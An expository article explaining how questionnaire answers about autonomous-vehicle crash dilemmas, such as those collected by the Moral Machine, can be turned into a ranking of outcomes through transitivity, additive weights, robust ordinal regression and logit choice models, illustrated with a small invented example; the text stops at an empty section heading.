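# Turning questionnaire answers into a ranking of outcomes for autonomous vehicle dilemmas

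## The dilemma, the questionnaire and the function

An autonomous vehicle dilemma is a situation in which every action open to a self-driving car harms someone. In the standard version, the brakes fail. *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) describes a car that is about to run over five pedestrians and can avoid them only by swerving into a barrier, which would kill its sole passenger. The case is based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit five people unless a bystander flips a switch to send it down a side track, where it will hit one. Philosophers traditionally used the trolley problem to test ethical principles against intuitions, and psychologists later used it to study how people make moral judgments. The problem is a practical one for self-driving cars because engineers write their software beforehand, so there is time to work out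 what the car should do, whereas a human driver in such a crash reacts on impulse.

One way to decide what an autonomous vehicle should do in a dilemma is to ask people. Researchers show respondents pairs of harmful outcomes and record which one each respondent would have the car bring about. They use the answers to build a preference function, a rule that takes any two outcomes, including pairs nobody has ever looked at, and returns the preferred one or a tie. A few dozen answers can't support such a general rule by themselves, so researchers also need assumptions, and most of the difficulty lies in those assumptions.

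In *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016) asked whether a group of people and machines making joint decisions could treat ethical principles like the preferences of one extra "dummy" member. They drew on voting theory but noted that it would need adapting, because elections usually have many voters and few candidates, while the options in AI problems are often combinations of features and can far outnumber the voters.

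A year later, *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) outlined a method much closer to the one discussed here. People judge a set of dilemmas, the dilemmas are described by features that moral philosophers and psychologists consider relevant, and a classifier trained on this data extends the judgments to new cases. For a car about to crash, the paper suggested using the expected number of lives lost under each action and which of the people involved were at fault. It also raised the possibility of letting models of many people's values vote on the options. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) later built such a system in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*.

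### The Moral Machine

The recipe needs a large stock of answers, and the largest comes from the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the MIT Media Lab and elsewhere launched in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes its format. A user sees two pictures under the question "What should the self-driving car do?" and clicks on one. In one picture the car stays on course and in the other it swerves. Both pictures show the same two groups of one to five characters, but a different group dies in each while the other survives. A button opens a written description in case the drawings are unclear. In one dilemma from the paper, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, and swerving kills the car's three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy.

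The twenty possible characters include adults, children, old people, a pregnant woman, doctors, athletes, executives, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Each session has thirteen dilemmas. Twelve test differences in gender, age, physical fitness, social status, species (people against pets) and the number of characters, with two dilemmas for each. The thirteenth is entirely random. The site also randomly varies which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one of the groups is in the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

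The site went viral. Awad and colleagues report 39.61 million decisions, in ten languages, from 233 countries, dependencies and territories. The accepted manuscript of their article gives the number of people as over 2.3 million, or roughly 17 decisions each, which is little more than one session of thirteen. Researchers still use the data. One of two recent examples, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026, *Algorithmic Impact* for short), keeps only respondents who gave between 100 and 500 answers, and who therefore took part in at least eight sessions.

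Some of the format's simplicity was deliberate. Awad and colleagues explain that they offered only two outcomes, and left out options such as driving more slowly and stopping safely, so that nobody could avoid the hard choice through a fully satisfying solution. The deaths in each picture are also certain, which they could not be with a real car. Users have to pick one of the two outcomes, even if they find them equally bad or have no idea which to choose. This is called a forced choice. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, also call their design a forced-choice experiment, but they gave respondents a status quo option in addition to the two actions.

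### Outcomes, answers and rankings

An outcome is what happens if the car takes one of its options. Researchers describe it by a list of features, which are recorded properties such as the number of adults killed or whether the car leaves its lane. The list matters because a function that works on features gives the same result for any two outcomes with the same feature values, however different they look to a person.

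Conitzer and colleagues give an example of what a description based only on casualties can miss. A runaway train will kill one person on the track ahead unless someone diverts it to another track, where it will kill one other person. The choice is symmetric in its casualties, yet many philosophers and many other people think that diverting the train is wrong and leaving it alone is not. Conitzer and colleagues therefore propose marking one of the available actions as the passive one. For a car, a feature that records whether it leaves its lane serves a similar purpose.

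An answer is a respondent's stated choice between the two outcomes of one dilemma. Conitzer and colleagues had in mind mainly judgments that an action is morally right or wrong, and a click on the Moral Machine carries less information than that. Somebody who picks swerving over staying has reported only that swerving is the less bad of the two, and may well think that both are wrong. A preference function built from such clicks can therefore rank outcomes, but it cannot determine whether even the better one is acceptable.

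Two assumptions connect a preference function with a ranking, which orders all outcomes from best to worst and allows ties. The first is completeness, which means that any two outcomes can be compared. Formally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, for any A and B, either A is at least as good as B or B is at least as good as A; if both hold, the two are tied. A preference function is complete by definition, since it always returns a winner or a tie. Completeness is much less obviously true of people, and according to the same entry, in many everyday cases we neither have nor need complete preferences. A tie differs from a failure to compare, because a person who declares a tie has weighed the two outcomes and found them equal.

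The second assumption is transitivity, which means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The definition of a preference function does not guarantee this. A function could return A over B, B over C and C over A, and a car with all three options would then have no best choice, because for each option another would be preferred. For a ranking, transitivity must also cover ties. If A ties with B and B ties with C, but A is preferred to C, no ordering from best to worst fits, even though the strict preferences form no cycle. A preference function that is transitive in this fuller sense amounts to a ranking of the outcomes, at least when there are finitely many.

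A car in a crash faces only one decision, and Hansson argues in *Decision theoretic foundations for axioms of rational preference* that guidance in a single decision problem requires much weaker postulates than completeness and transitivity. That seems right, and if engineers knew which two outcomes a car would one day face, they could ask about only those two. They don't know, so the function has to cover all the outcomes.

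### More pairs than questions

Apart from one random dilemma in each session, Awad and colleagues draw the Moral Machine's dilemmas from a space of about 26 million, and they note that a user is extremely unlikely to see the same one twice. Even a respondent who gives 500 answers covers only about 0.002 per cent of that space. Pooling everyone's answers gives an average of about one and a half answers per possible dilemma, but it assumes that one person's answer can stand in for another's.

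Smaller studies have the same problem. Gros and colleagues described outcomes by six attributes, among them physical harm, legality and moral responsibility, with four levels each. That allows 4,096 outcomes, though they excluded some combinations, partly because people in a pilot study found them incoherent. Each of their 89 respondents, all students at Dutch universities, saw 24 choices. When a feature can vary continuously, the possibilities cannot all be listed. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that if a passenger's age is treated as continuous, a car might face uncountably many scenarios.

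A table of recorded answers can't serve as a preference function because it would be blank for nearly every dilemma. The function has to use the features of dilemmas to infer preferences in some from answers to others. An answer about two old men on a crossing can inform a dilemma about three old women only because the two cases share recorded features, and only under some assumption about how those features combine.

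Such a function can rank outcomes even in dilemmas very different from those in the questionnaire. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) uses the Moral Machine answers to derive a list of 24 weights for each country. Each weight is a number that expresses how much a feature counts. The paper then applies the weights to 10,000 randomly generated dilemmas and treats the outcome they favour in each one as that country's choice. Nobody answered these dilemmas, whose features take random values between −1 and 1, and it is hard to see what crash a typical one would depict.

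### Four answers from one respondent

Readers can follow the construction by hand in a small invented case. It has three features: the number of adults killed, the number of children killed, and whether the car leaves its lane. One respondent answers four questions, and in each the car can stay in its lane or swerve out of it.

| Answer | If the car stays | If the car swerves | The respondent's choice |
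|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one adult dies | one adult dies | stay |
| 2 | two adults die | one adult dies | swerve |
| 3 | one child dies | one adult dies | swerve |
| 4 | three adults die | one child dies | swerve |

Each answer is easy to understand. In answer 1, the deaths are the same on both sides, so the lane is the only recorded feature that can explain the choice. Other things equal, this respondent would rather the car did not swerve. Her reluctance has a limit, because in answer 2 she accepts a swerve that results in one fewer adult death. In answer 3, she accepts a swerve that saves a child but kills an adult. The priority she gives a child is also limited, since in answer 4 she saves three adults rather than one child, even though the car must leave its lane to do so.

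Suppose that at most five adults and five children die in any outcome, and that somebody always dies. There are then 35 possible combinations of deaths. Each can happen whether the car stays in its lane or swerves, which makes 70 outcomes and 2,415 pairs of outcomes. The respondent has settled four of these pairs. In 1,225 of the pairs, the car stays in one outcome and swerves in the other. The remaining pairs can also matter, since a car might be able to swerve either left or right.

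Transitivity adds two comparisons to the four the respondent made directly. She prefers staying in lane and killing one adult to swerving and killing one adult (answer 1), and she prefers swerving and killing one adult to staying and killing two adults (answer 2). She must therefore prefer one dead adult to two when the car stays in its lane, although the questionnaire didn't include that comparison. Answers 1 and 3 together imply in the same way that she prefers one dead adult to one dead child when the car stays in its lane. Together, the stated and implied preferences rank only six of the 2,415 pairs of outcomes.

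Some of the other 2,409 have answers that seem obvious but do not follow from a respondent's questionnaire answers, even if we assume completeness and transitivity. For example, if staying kills five adults and swerving kills one, a respondent who gave answer 2 will surely swerve. Inferring this requires the further assumption that more deaths of the same kind make an outcome worse, and whoever builds the function has to supply it.

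A function built from the table must return her choice in each of the four dilemmas she answered, and a winner or a tie for every other pair. These results must form a single ranking, so the function cannot rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Many different functions can meet these requirements. For example, her answers allow either choice when staying kills two adults and swerving kills one child. She would swerve into a child to save three adults (answer 4), but she puts a child ahead of a single adult (answer 3), and two adults fall between those cases.

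## From consistent answers to a ranking

The respondent's four answers mention six outcomes. The car can stay in its lane and kill one adult, two adults, three adults or one child, or it can swerve and kill one adult or one child. Six outcomes make 15 pairs. She answered four directly and two more follow by transitivity, so nine remain. Whoever builds the function can ask her about those nine or make an assumption that determines their order.

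### Too many rankings

Her answers can be extended to a full ranking. In 1930 the mathematician Edward Szpilrajn proved that if a set of strict preferences contains no cycle, the missing comparisons can always be filled in without creating one. Kotaro Suzumura extended the result in 1976 to preferences that include ties. In the version in *Single-crossing dominance* (2019), a complete and transitive extension exists if and only if no chain of outcomes, each at least as good as the next, ends with an outcome strictly preferred to the first. So a builder only has to check the answers for such chains, and her four answers contain none.

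But there are usually many extensions. Her answers are compatible with thirty rankings of the six outcomes, not counting those with ties. In one of the thirty, the best outcome is swerving and killing a child, the next best is staying and killing three adults, and killing just one adult comes after both. This ranking is absurd, but only because of comparisons the questionnaire never asked her to make.

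Transitivity doesn't determine the order of any of the nine remaining pairs. According to a corollary in the same paper, if a transitive set of preferences leaves two outcomes uncompared, it can be extended to rank either one above the other.

### Weights as inequalities

The usual remedy is to assume additive weights. Each feature gets one weight, and the weighted sum of an outcome's features is its loss score, which measures how bad the outcome is. The function ranks the outcome with the lower score as better. Here an adult's death can have weight 1, a child's death weight c, and leaving the lane weight s.

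Fixing the adult's weight at 1 doesn't affect the ranking, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number never changes which of two outcomes scores lower. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) makes the same point about linear functions fitted to Moral Machine answers, noting that only the direction of the weight vector matters. The adult's weight must be positive, but answers 1 and 2 already imply that, because she minds leaving the lane and minds a second dead adult more.

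Each answer now becomes an inequality.

| Answer | Score of the outcome she chose | Score of the outcome she rejected | What the answer implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 + s | s > 0 |
| 2 | 1 + s | 2 | s < 1 |
| 3 | 1 + s | c | c > 1 + s |
| 4 | c + s | 3 | c < 3 − s |

On a graph with s on the horizontal axis and c on the vertical axis, the weights that satisfy all four inequalities form a triangle with corners at (0, 1), (0, 3) and (1, 2). The triangle excludes its edges, because weights on an edge would make her indifferent in a case where she stated a preference. Her weights could be any point inside. At every such point, a child's death counts for more than one adult's death and less than three, and leaving the lane counts for less than one adult's death.

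Answer 2 is redundant. If c is more than 1 + s and less than 3 − s, then s must be less than 1, so a builder who had asked the other three questions first could have predicted answer 2.

If one outcome in a pair has the lower score at every point of the triangle, it ranks better under all the weights she could have. This settles seven of the nine remaining pairs. For example, killing one child by swerving always scores worse than killing one child in lane, because c + s is always more than c. The two open pairs both compare killing two adults in lane, which scores 2, with killing one child. The child's death scores c if the car stays in lane and c + s if it swerves, and inside the triangle either number can be above or below 2.

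Only three of the thirty rankings remain (again leaving out ties). In all three, killing one adult in lane is best, killing one adult by swerving is second and killing three adults is worst. In between, killing a child in lane ranks above killing a child by swerving. The three rankings differ only in whether killing two adults ranks above both child outcomes, below both, or between them.

*Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) calls one option necessarily preferred to another if it is at least as good under every function compatible with the answers, and possibly preferred if it is at least as good under at least one such function. In seven pairs, exactly one outcome is now necessarily preferred to the other. In the two open pairs, each outcome is possibly preferred to the other.

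### What additivity adds

Those seven pairs also follow from weaker assumptions, without adding anything up. We only need to assume that more deaths of the same kind make an outcome worse, and that leaving the lane does too when the deaths are the same. For instance, killing one child in lane is then better than killing one child by swerving, which by answer 4 is better than killing three adults in lane. The other six pairs follow in similar ways.

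Additivity is useful for ranking the outcomes that her answers never mention. The table shows how many pairs have a settled order as the assumptions get stronger, first among the six outcomes and then among all 70.

| Assumed in addition to the four answers | Settled among 6 outcomes (15 pairs) | Settled among 70 outcomes (2,415 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 |
| Transitivity | 6 | 6 |
| Transitivity, and more harm of any recorded kind is worse | 13 | 1,221 |
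| Additive weights | 13 | 2,195 |

If we assume additive weights, four answers determine which outcome ranks higher in about 91 per cent of all pairs. That falls to about half without additive weights, even if we assume that more harm is worse.

In one of the extra pairs, staying kills two children and swerving kills two adults. She never saw a case in which two children die, but the function selects swerving because that follows from her other answers. Killing an adult by swerving is better than killing a child in lane (answer 3), so with one more dead adult on both sides, killing two adults by swerving is better than killing an adult and a child in lane. Killing an adult and a child in lane is better than killing them by swerving (answer 1), and killing them by swerving is better than killing two children in lane (answer 3, with a dead child added to both sides).

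Belahcene, Labreuche and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps*, propose chains of this kind as explanations for people who have to justify a recommendation. Each step should be simple enough to accept on its own, and the recommendation then follows by transitivity. They show that the chains can become arbitrarily long in general, but their length is bounded when each feature has only two levels. A chain also lets a critic see which step to dispute. For example, anyone who thinks a second child's death adds less harm than the first has reason to question the step that adds a dead child to both sides, because that child is the only child to die on one side and the second on the other.

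### Two adults or one child

In one of the open dilemmas, two adults die if the car stays and one child dies if it swerves. Staying scores 2 and swerving scores c + s, so the function should choose swerving if c + s is less than 2. The line c + s = 2 cuts off a corner containing a quarter of the triangle's area. Swerving has the lower score in that corner, and staying has the lower score in the rest of the triangle.

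A builder who picks one point in the triangle gets an answer to every dilemma, including this one, but the answer may depend only on which point they picked. *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions* (Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with four items that a person ranks individually. The values 1, 2, 3 and 5 fit the ranking, and so do 1, 3, 4 and 5. Under the first set of values, the person prefers the least and most valued items together to the middle two (6 against 5), but under the second set, they prefer the middle two (7 against 6).

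If we must pick a single point, one near the middle seems natural. *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, by Toubia, Hauser and Simester, uses the analytic centre to infer what consumers want from their choices between products. This is the point that maximises the product of the margins by which the inequalities hold. For our triangle it is (1/3, 2), which is also the balance point. Swerving scores 2⅓ there, so the car stays. If we include the redundant answer 2 in the product, the centre moves to (1/4, 2). The car still stays, but it is a little awkward that an answer with no new information can move the estimate.

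Another approach uses the whole triangle. If every point in it is equally likely, the chance that she would want the car to swerve is 25 per cent. Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007), in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, point out that the earlier method had tacitly assumed this uniform distribution. Gilbert and colleagues trace a related rule to Charnetski and Soland. It chooses the option that does better under the larger share of the compatible weights, so the car stays under this rule too.

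A more cautious builder looks at worst cases. The worst score for staying is 2, whatever her weights are, and the worst for swerving is almost 3, so staying is safer. The builder could instead compare worst-case regret, which is how much worse the chosen option could turn out than the other. The options tie on this measure, because either could turn out almost one adult's death worse than the other. The choice of measure also matters in larger problems. In tests on synthetic data, *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) found that questions chosen to improve worst-case utility did better on that measure, while questions chosen to reduce worst-case regret did better on regret.

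All of these methods have a weakness, which is that their results depend on how we scale the weights. I fixed the adult's weight at 1, while Toubia, Hauser and Garcia make the weights sum to 100 and other researchers make them sum to 1. Her answers determine only the ratios between the weights, so every one of these scales fits them equally well.

| Method | Adult's weight is 1 | Weights sum to 1 |
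|---|---|---|
| Use the balance point of the region | stay | tie |
| Share of the region in which swerving scores lower | 1/4 | 4/9 |
| Pick the lower worst-case score | stay | swerve |
| Pick the smaller worst-case regret | tie | swerve |
| Answer only if all the weights agree | no answer | no answer |

Adult deaths and child deaths are both units that people can understand, but measuring the scores in child deaths makes the worst-case score favour swerving again. So a builder who reports "a 25 per cent chance that she would swerve" has added an assumption about scale that nobody asked the respondent about. Only the last row of the table doesn't need such an assumption.

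### Leaving the question open

Gilbert and colleagues take the option in that last row. They prefer no prediction to a wrong one, and they accept that their method returns only a partial ranking. That is sensible for a study of what people want, but harder to accept in a car, which will do something whether or not the function returns an answer.

Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* defends incomplete or uncertain rankings using results from population ethics, the part of philosophy that compares populations of different sizes and levels of wellbeing. Gustaf Arrhenius proved that every complete ordering of populations has at least one consequence that most people find very hard to accept. One such consequence is that for any population of very happy people, some vastly larger population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better. In the proofs,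 each ethical principle requires one comparison between populations, and together these comparisons form a cycle.

Eckersley argues that learning the ordering from people doesn't avoid this problem, because people's choices between pairs reflect the same conflicting principles. If the learned function is a complete ordering, it must still violate one of them. Giving up a principle is possible in theory, but he thinks it would be irresponsible to build that into a high-stakes system without political consensus on which one to give up.

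He therefore proposes that the system instead use either a partial order, in which some outcomes are incommensurable, or a probability for each comparison. Neither removes the conflict, and he proves how much uncertainty must remain. In a partial order, at least two links of the cycle must stay undecided, because if only one did, transitivity would settle it from the others. With probabilities, every complete ranking breaks at least one link, so in a cycle of n links, at least one link must have a probability of 1/n or more of being broken. For a cycle of three links, that is one in three.

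The respondent's answers contain no cycle, and her preference about two adults and one child is open only because nobody has asked her about it. Eckersley is concerned with conflicts that more questions would not resolve. He thinks they probably also arise between other competing objectives, but his theorems don't show that they arise in crashes. He also thinks that dilemmas for self-driving cars have received far too much attention, and that weapons, criminal sentencing and the allocation of medical resources are more pressing cases.

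He lists things a system might do when its ordering doesn't rank the options, including doing nothing, asking a human, choosing at random and treating the options as equally good. He admits that none is ideal. In a car with failed brakes there is no time to ask anyone, and doing nothing means staying in lane, which is one of the two outcomes in dispute. It still seems worth keeping the partial ranking as a record of what the answers support, and writing the fallback rule down separately. Otherwise someone could later mistake a rule such as "when in doubt, stay" for something the respondent said.

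### Choosing the next question

While the respondent is still available, it is better to ask her more questions. Each question corresponds to a line, and her answer rules out everything on one side of it. A question whose line misses the triangle is wasted, as the question behind answer 2 would have been if it had come last. A question whose line cuts off only a sliver will usually reveal very little. The safest choice is a line that divides the triangle into equal areas, because either answer then rules out half of it.

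One such question compares two adults with one child when both options involve leaving the lane, perhaps because the car can swerve left or right. The scores are 2 + s and c + s. The lane term s cancels out, so her answer depends only on whether c is more or less than 2, and the line c = 2 divides the triangle in half.

If she would rather kill the two adults, then c is more than 2. That means c + s is also more than 2, so the car should stay in the earlier dilemma, and all 15 pairs now have an answer. If she would rather kill the child, then c is less than 2, and the earlier dilemma remains open because the line c + s = 2 cuts the smaller triangle in half. Asking her about that dilemma directly would then finish the ranking.

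Toubia and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure for problems with many features, where nobody can draw the region. Their algorithm finds the region's centre and its longest axis, then looks for a question whose dividing surface passes through the centre at a right angle to that axis. Cutting across the long axis keeps the region from becoming long and thin, which would leave some combination of weights very uncertain. In the triangle, the longest side runs from (0, 1) to (0, 3), and the line c = 2 crosses it at a right angle and passes through the centre. The procedure therefore agrees with the choice made by hand. (The scale matters here as well: if the weights sum to 1, the same question divides the region two to one.)

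If the builder only needs to decide the original dilemma, rather than shrink the region as much as possible, it is better to ask about that dilemma at once, even though its line divides the triangle one to three. Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, tested a method with a similar aim, which chooses each question to improve the worst-case utility of the option it will finally recommend. The options were 25 simulated policies for giving critical care beds to COVID-19 patients, described by 16 features such as life-years saved and survival in each age group.

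Each of the 193 participants answered ten questions chosen by the algorithm and ten chosen at random, in one order or the other. The researchers then computed a recommended policy from each set of answers and asked the participant which was better. Of the 155 people who had a preference, 94 chose the policy based on the algorithm's questions and 61 chose the one based on random questions, a real but modest advantage for the algorithm. The participants were online workers, mostly young and white, imagining themselves as hospital staff.

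Halving relies on every answer being right. As Toubia and colleagues note, one mistaken choice can discard the part of the region that contains the person's true weights, and no later question will restore it.

### When the weights don't add up

Additive weights cannot represent a feature that matters only in combination with another. For example, someone might blame an adult, but not a small child, for crossing on a red light. With additive weights, crossing on red changes the score by the same amount whoever is crossing.

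The lane can cause the same problem. A second respondent might want the car to stay when one adult dies either way, but to swerve when one child dies either way. Her first preference requires s to be positive and her second requires it to be negative. Her answers form no cycle, so a ranking that respects both of them exists, but it can't come from adding up weights for these three features.

No weights fit a respondent's strict answers exactly when some list of those answers, with repeats allowed, has the same feature totals for the chosen outcomes as for the rejected ones. Equal feature totals give equal total scores under any weights, but the chosen outcomes must have a lower total score. The second respondent fails this test with two answers, because the chosen outcomes together involve one dead adult, one dead child and one departure from the lane, and so do the rejected outcomes.

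A numerical score of some kind is much easier to get. With finitely many outcomes, every ranking has one, because each outcome can be scored by the number of outcomes better than it. When features such as speed or age vary continuously, a ranking may have no score. Suppose a person always puts the lower risk of death first and looks at age only when the risks are equal. Each level of risk would need its own interval of scores to fit the different ages, and the number line can't hold that many separate intervals. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in the 1950s that continuity rules out such cases. If tiny changes in the features never reverse a clear preference, a complete and transitive ranking has a continuous score.

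For that score to be additive, preferences also have to be independent, meaning that any feature values two outcomes share make no difference to which one is preferred. Belahcene and colleagues describe this as ignoring the criteria on which two options are equal. Debreu proved in 1960 that independence and continuity are enough for an additive score when at least three features matter. With only two, a further condition is needed.

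David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky later gave an algebraic version in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971). Instead of continuity, it requires, roughly, that a change in one feature can be offset exactly by a change in another, and that no feature is infinitely more important than the rest. The example doesn't allow exact offsets, because the number of deaths is always whole and leaving the lane counts for only a fraction of one adult death. A builder with a finite questionnaire has to use the test of equal totals instead.

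Even these theorems allow more freedom than the weights used here, which are fixed per death. Their definition of "additive" allows the second adult's death to count for less than the first, as long as the amount doesn't depend on the other features.

### Combined and missing features

A builder could account for an interaction by adding another feature, in this case killing a child while leaving the lane, with a weight t that may be positive or negative. This accommodates the second respondent, but the first respondent's four answers then no longer put any lower limit on the score for swerving into a child, and the number of open pairs among her six outcomes rises from two to six.

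Gilbert and colleagues study this trade-off. With enough interaction weights, a function can represent any ranking, but *n* yes-or-no features then require 2ⁿ − 1 weights, or over 16 million for 24 features. They look for the simplest sets of weights that fit the answers and make a prediction only when all those sets agree. In one of their examples, four items are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, but the first three together carry a penalty of 10. Five weights reproduce the person's entire ranking, while a model with every interaction of up to three items would need 14. Preferring simple models is reasonable when there are few answers, but a person's moral views may not be simple.

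A feature missing from the list is harder to detect. Suppose the adult in the car's path in answer 1 was crossing on red, the adult in the other lane had a green light, and nobody recorded the signals. The respondent may have chosen to stay only because of the signals and not care about lanes. The builder would still conclude that s is positive, and the function would penalise swerves even in dilemmas where everyone obeys the signals. It would also return a tie whenever two outcomes differ only in who had the green light, although she has a clear preference.

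Her four answers would still fit the triangle perfectly. More answers might expose the mistake, particularly if the questionnaire varies the signals at random, as the Moral Machine does. With only a few answers per person, a missing feature can easily coincide with a recorded one, and a perfect fit is then no evidence that the list of features is complete.

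## Estimating weights from choice frequencies

Inequalities are useful only if some set of weights satisfies all of them, which is rare when more than one person answers. Suppose 100 people face the dilemma in which one adult dies whether the car stays or swerves, and 60 of them choose staying. Their answers imply that the lane weight s is positive, while the other 40 answers imply that it is negative. But a group that splits 60 to 40 is presumably less reluctant to swerve than one that splits 95 to 5, and a random-utility model quantifies that difference.

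Such a model assumes that people perceive each outcome's loss score with some random error and choose whichever outcome seems less bad at the time. The outcome with the lower true score therefore wins most of the time, and it wins more often when the gap between the scores is large. (Economists usually speak of utility, which here is just the loss score with its sign reversed.)

### Three versions of the model

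Write L(A) and L(B) for the loss scores of two outcomes. In the 1920s the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that the errors follow a normal distribution. If they are independent and equally large for every outcome, the probability that someone chooses A is

P(A) = Φ((L(B) − L(A)) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors. The statistician Frederick Mosteller later worked out how to estimate the scores, so the model carries both names. Noothigattu and colleagues used it in their voting system.

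Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's model of 1952 gives each option a positive strength π, and an option's chance of winning is its share of the total:

P(A) = π(A) / (π(A) + π(B))

This version does not use features, so it cannot rank an outcome that nobody has judged. Thapa, Griffith and Rathore, in *Human Preferences in Moral Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, fit it to Moral Machine answers separately for each case, such as one person against three or two against five. With one comparison per fit, the strengths only restate the percentage of people who chose each side. A single scale for all the options can compare any two of them, but it cannot rank options that are not on it. *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* tested "value-of-life" scales of this kind by putting people in the driver's seat of a virtual car and having them choose which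 of two randomly paired obstacles to hit.

The logit model calculates the strengths from features. If π is e^(−L), with L the weighted sum of an outcome's features, then

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(L(B) − L(A))))

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, credit Daniel McFadden with proving that this formula follows when the errors have a particular distribution, which he called Weibull and statisticians now usually call Gumbel. Doubling all the weights and all the errors would leave every probability unchanged, so the logit model fixes the size of the errors. A large weight can therefore mean that people care a great deal about a feature, or only that they answer consistently.

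### Working out the weights by hand

The logit formula is easy to invert because the logarithm of the odds equals the difference between the scores. Suppose a crowd answers the first three dilemmas from the earlier questionnaire. The adult's weight is now a rather than 1, because the size of the errors already sets the scale.

| Dilemma | The crowd's choice | Equation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
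| 1. One adult dies either way | 60% stay | s = ln(60/40) | s = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 |
| 2. Staying kills two adults, swerving kills one | 80% swerve | a − s = ln(80/20) | a = ln 6 ≈ 1.79 |
| 3. Staying kills one child, swerving kills one adult | 70% swerve | c − a − s = ln(70/30) | c = ln 21 ≈ 3.04 |

These weights predict choices in dilemmas the crowd never saw. In dilemma 4, staying kills three adults and swerving kills one child. The gap is 3a − c − s = ln(216/31.5), so the odds of swerving are about 6.9 to 1 and the model predicts that 87 per cent will swerve. If only two adults are in the car's path, the gap is 2a − c − s = ln(36/31.5), so the odds fall to 8 to 7 and the predicted share who swerve falls to 53 per cent.

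The builder gets a preference function by comparing the scores and ignoring the probabilities. The option with a probability above 50 per cent is preferred, so the function favours swerving for two adults exactly as it does for three. Dividing by the adult's weight gives a weight of 1.70 for the child and 0.23 for the lane. That point lies inside the triangle from the single respondent's answers, but in the corner that favours swerving, whereas the triangle's centre favoured staying.

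The choice of formula hardly matters here. The Thurstone-Mosteller version, fitted to the same three percentages, predicts 88 and 53 per cent. The two versions differ substantially only in lopsided cases. If staying kills five adults and swerving kills one, the logit version predicts that about one person in 865 would choose to stay, and the Thurstone-Mosteller version about one in 54,000, but both rank swerving above staying.

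Sampling error matters much more. If 100 people answered each dilemma, a 95 per cent confidence interval around the 53 per cent prediction runs from about 35 to 71 per cent. Distinguishing 53 per cent from an even split would take around 3,300 people per dilemma.

The percentages also do not show whether individuals are uncertain or disagree with each other. Each person might stay six times out of ten, or 60 people in 100 might always stay and the other 40 always swerve. The fitted lane weight is the same in both cases, but in the second it does not describe any individual's preferences.

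### More dilemmas than weights

Three weights can reproduce these three percentages exactly, so the perfect fit is no evidence for the model. Real questionnaires have far more dilemmas than weights, and the builder needs a way to choose between imperfect fits. The usual criterion is the likelihood. For each answer, take the probability that the model gives to the choice the person made, and multiply these probabilities together. The best weights are those that make the product largest. In practice, researchers maximise its logarithm, which for the logit model is

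Σ ln P(chosen outcome)

summed over all the answers.

Suppose that 100 people answered each of the first three dilemmas and another 100 answer dilemma 4, but only 70 of them swerve instead of the predicted 87. No weights fit all four percentages. The maximum-likelihood weights still predict 60 per cent staying in dilemma 1, but they predict about 73 per cent swerving in each of the others, which is too low for dilemma 2 and too high for dilemmas 3 and 4. With these weights, a child's death counts exactly as much as two adults' deaths, so only the lane matters in a choice between two adults and one child. The prediction for that choice falls to 40 per cent swerving, so adding the result from dilemma 4 changes the function's decision from swerving to staying.

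### A respondent who never wavers

Maximum likelihood gives no estimate for the respondent whose four answers were perfectly consistent. Any weights inside her triangle give each of her choices a probability above one half, and multiplying all the weights by ten widens every gap and raises all four probabilities. With weights of 1 for an adult, 2 for a child and ⅓ for the lane, the likelihood of her answers is 17 per cent. Ten times those weights give 96 per cent, and thirty times give 99.995 per cent. As the weights grow, the likelihood approaches 1 without reaching it, so no set of weights maximises it. Statisticians call this separation. Software may report an error, or it may stop at large weights that depend on its settings.

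The standard remedy is a prior, which is a probability distribution for the weights before any answers come in, or equivalently a penalty on large weights. A common choice is a normal distribution centred on zero, which subtracts a multiple of the sum of the squared weights from the log-likelihood. This always gives finite estimates, but the builder has to choose the distribution's width.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Adult | Child | Lane | Two adults against one child |
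|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.26 | −0.37 | 73% swerve |
| 10 | 4.1 | 7.6 | 1.3 | 34% swerve |

With the wider prior, the function matches all four of her answers and has the car stay in the open dilemma. With the narrow prior, the car swerves in the open dilemma. The lane weight is also negative, so the car swerves when one adult dies either way, although she chose to stay. She swerved in the other three dilemmas, so a general preference for swerving can account for most of her answers without the large weights that a narrow prior penalizes. A builder who uses a prior should therefore check that the finished function still reproduces the respondent's own choices, which was unnecessary with the exact method.

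### Learning from the rest of a group

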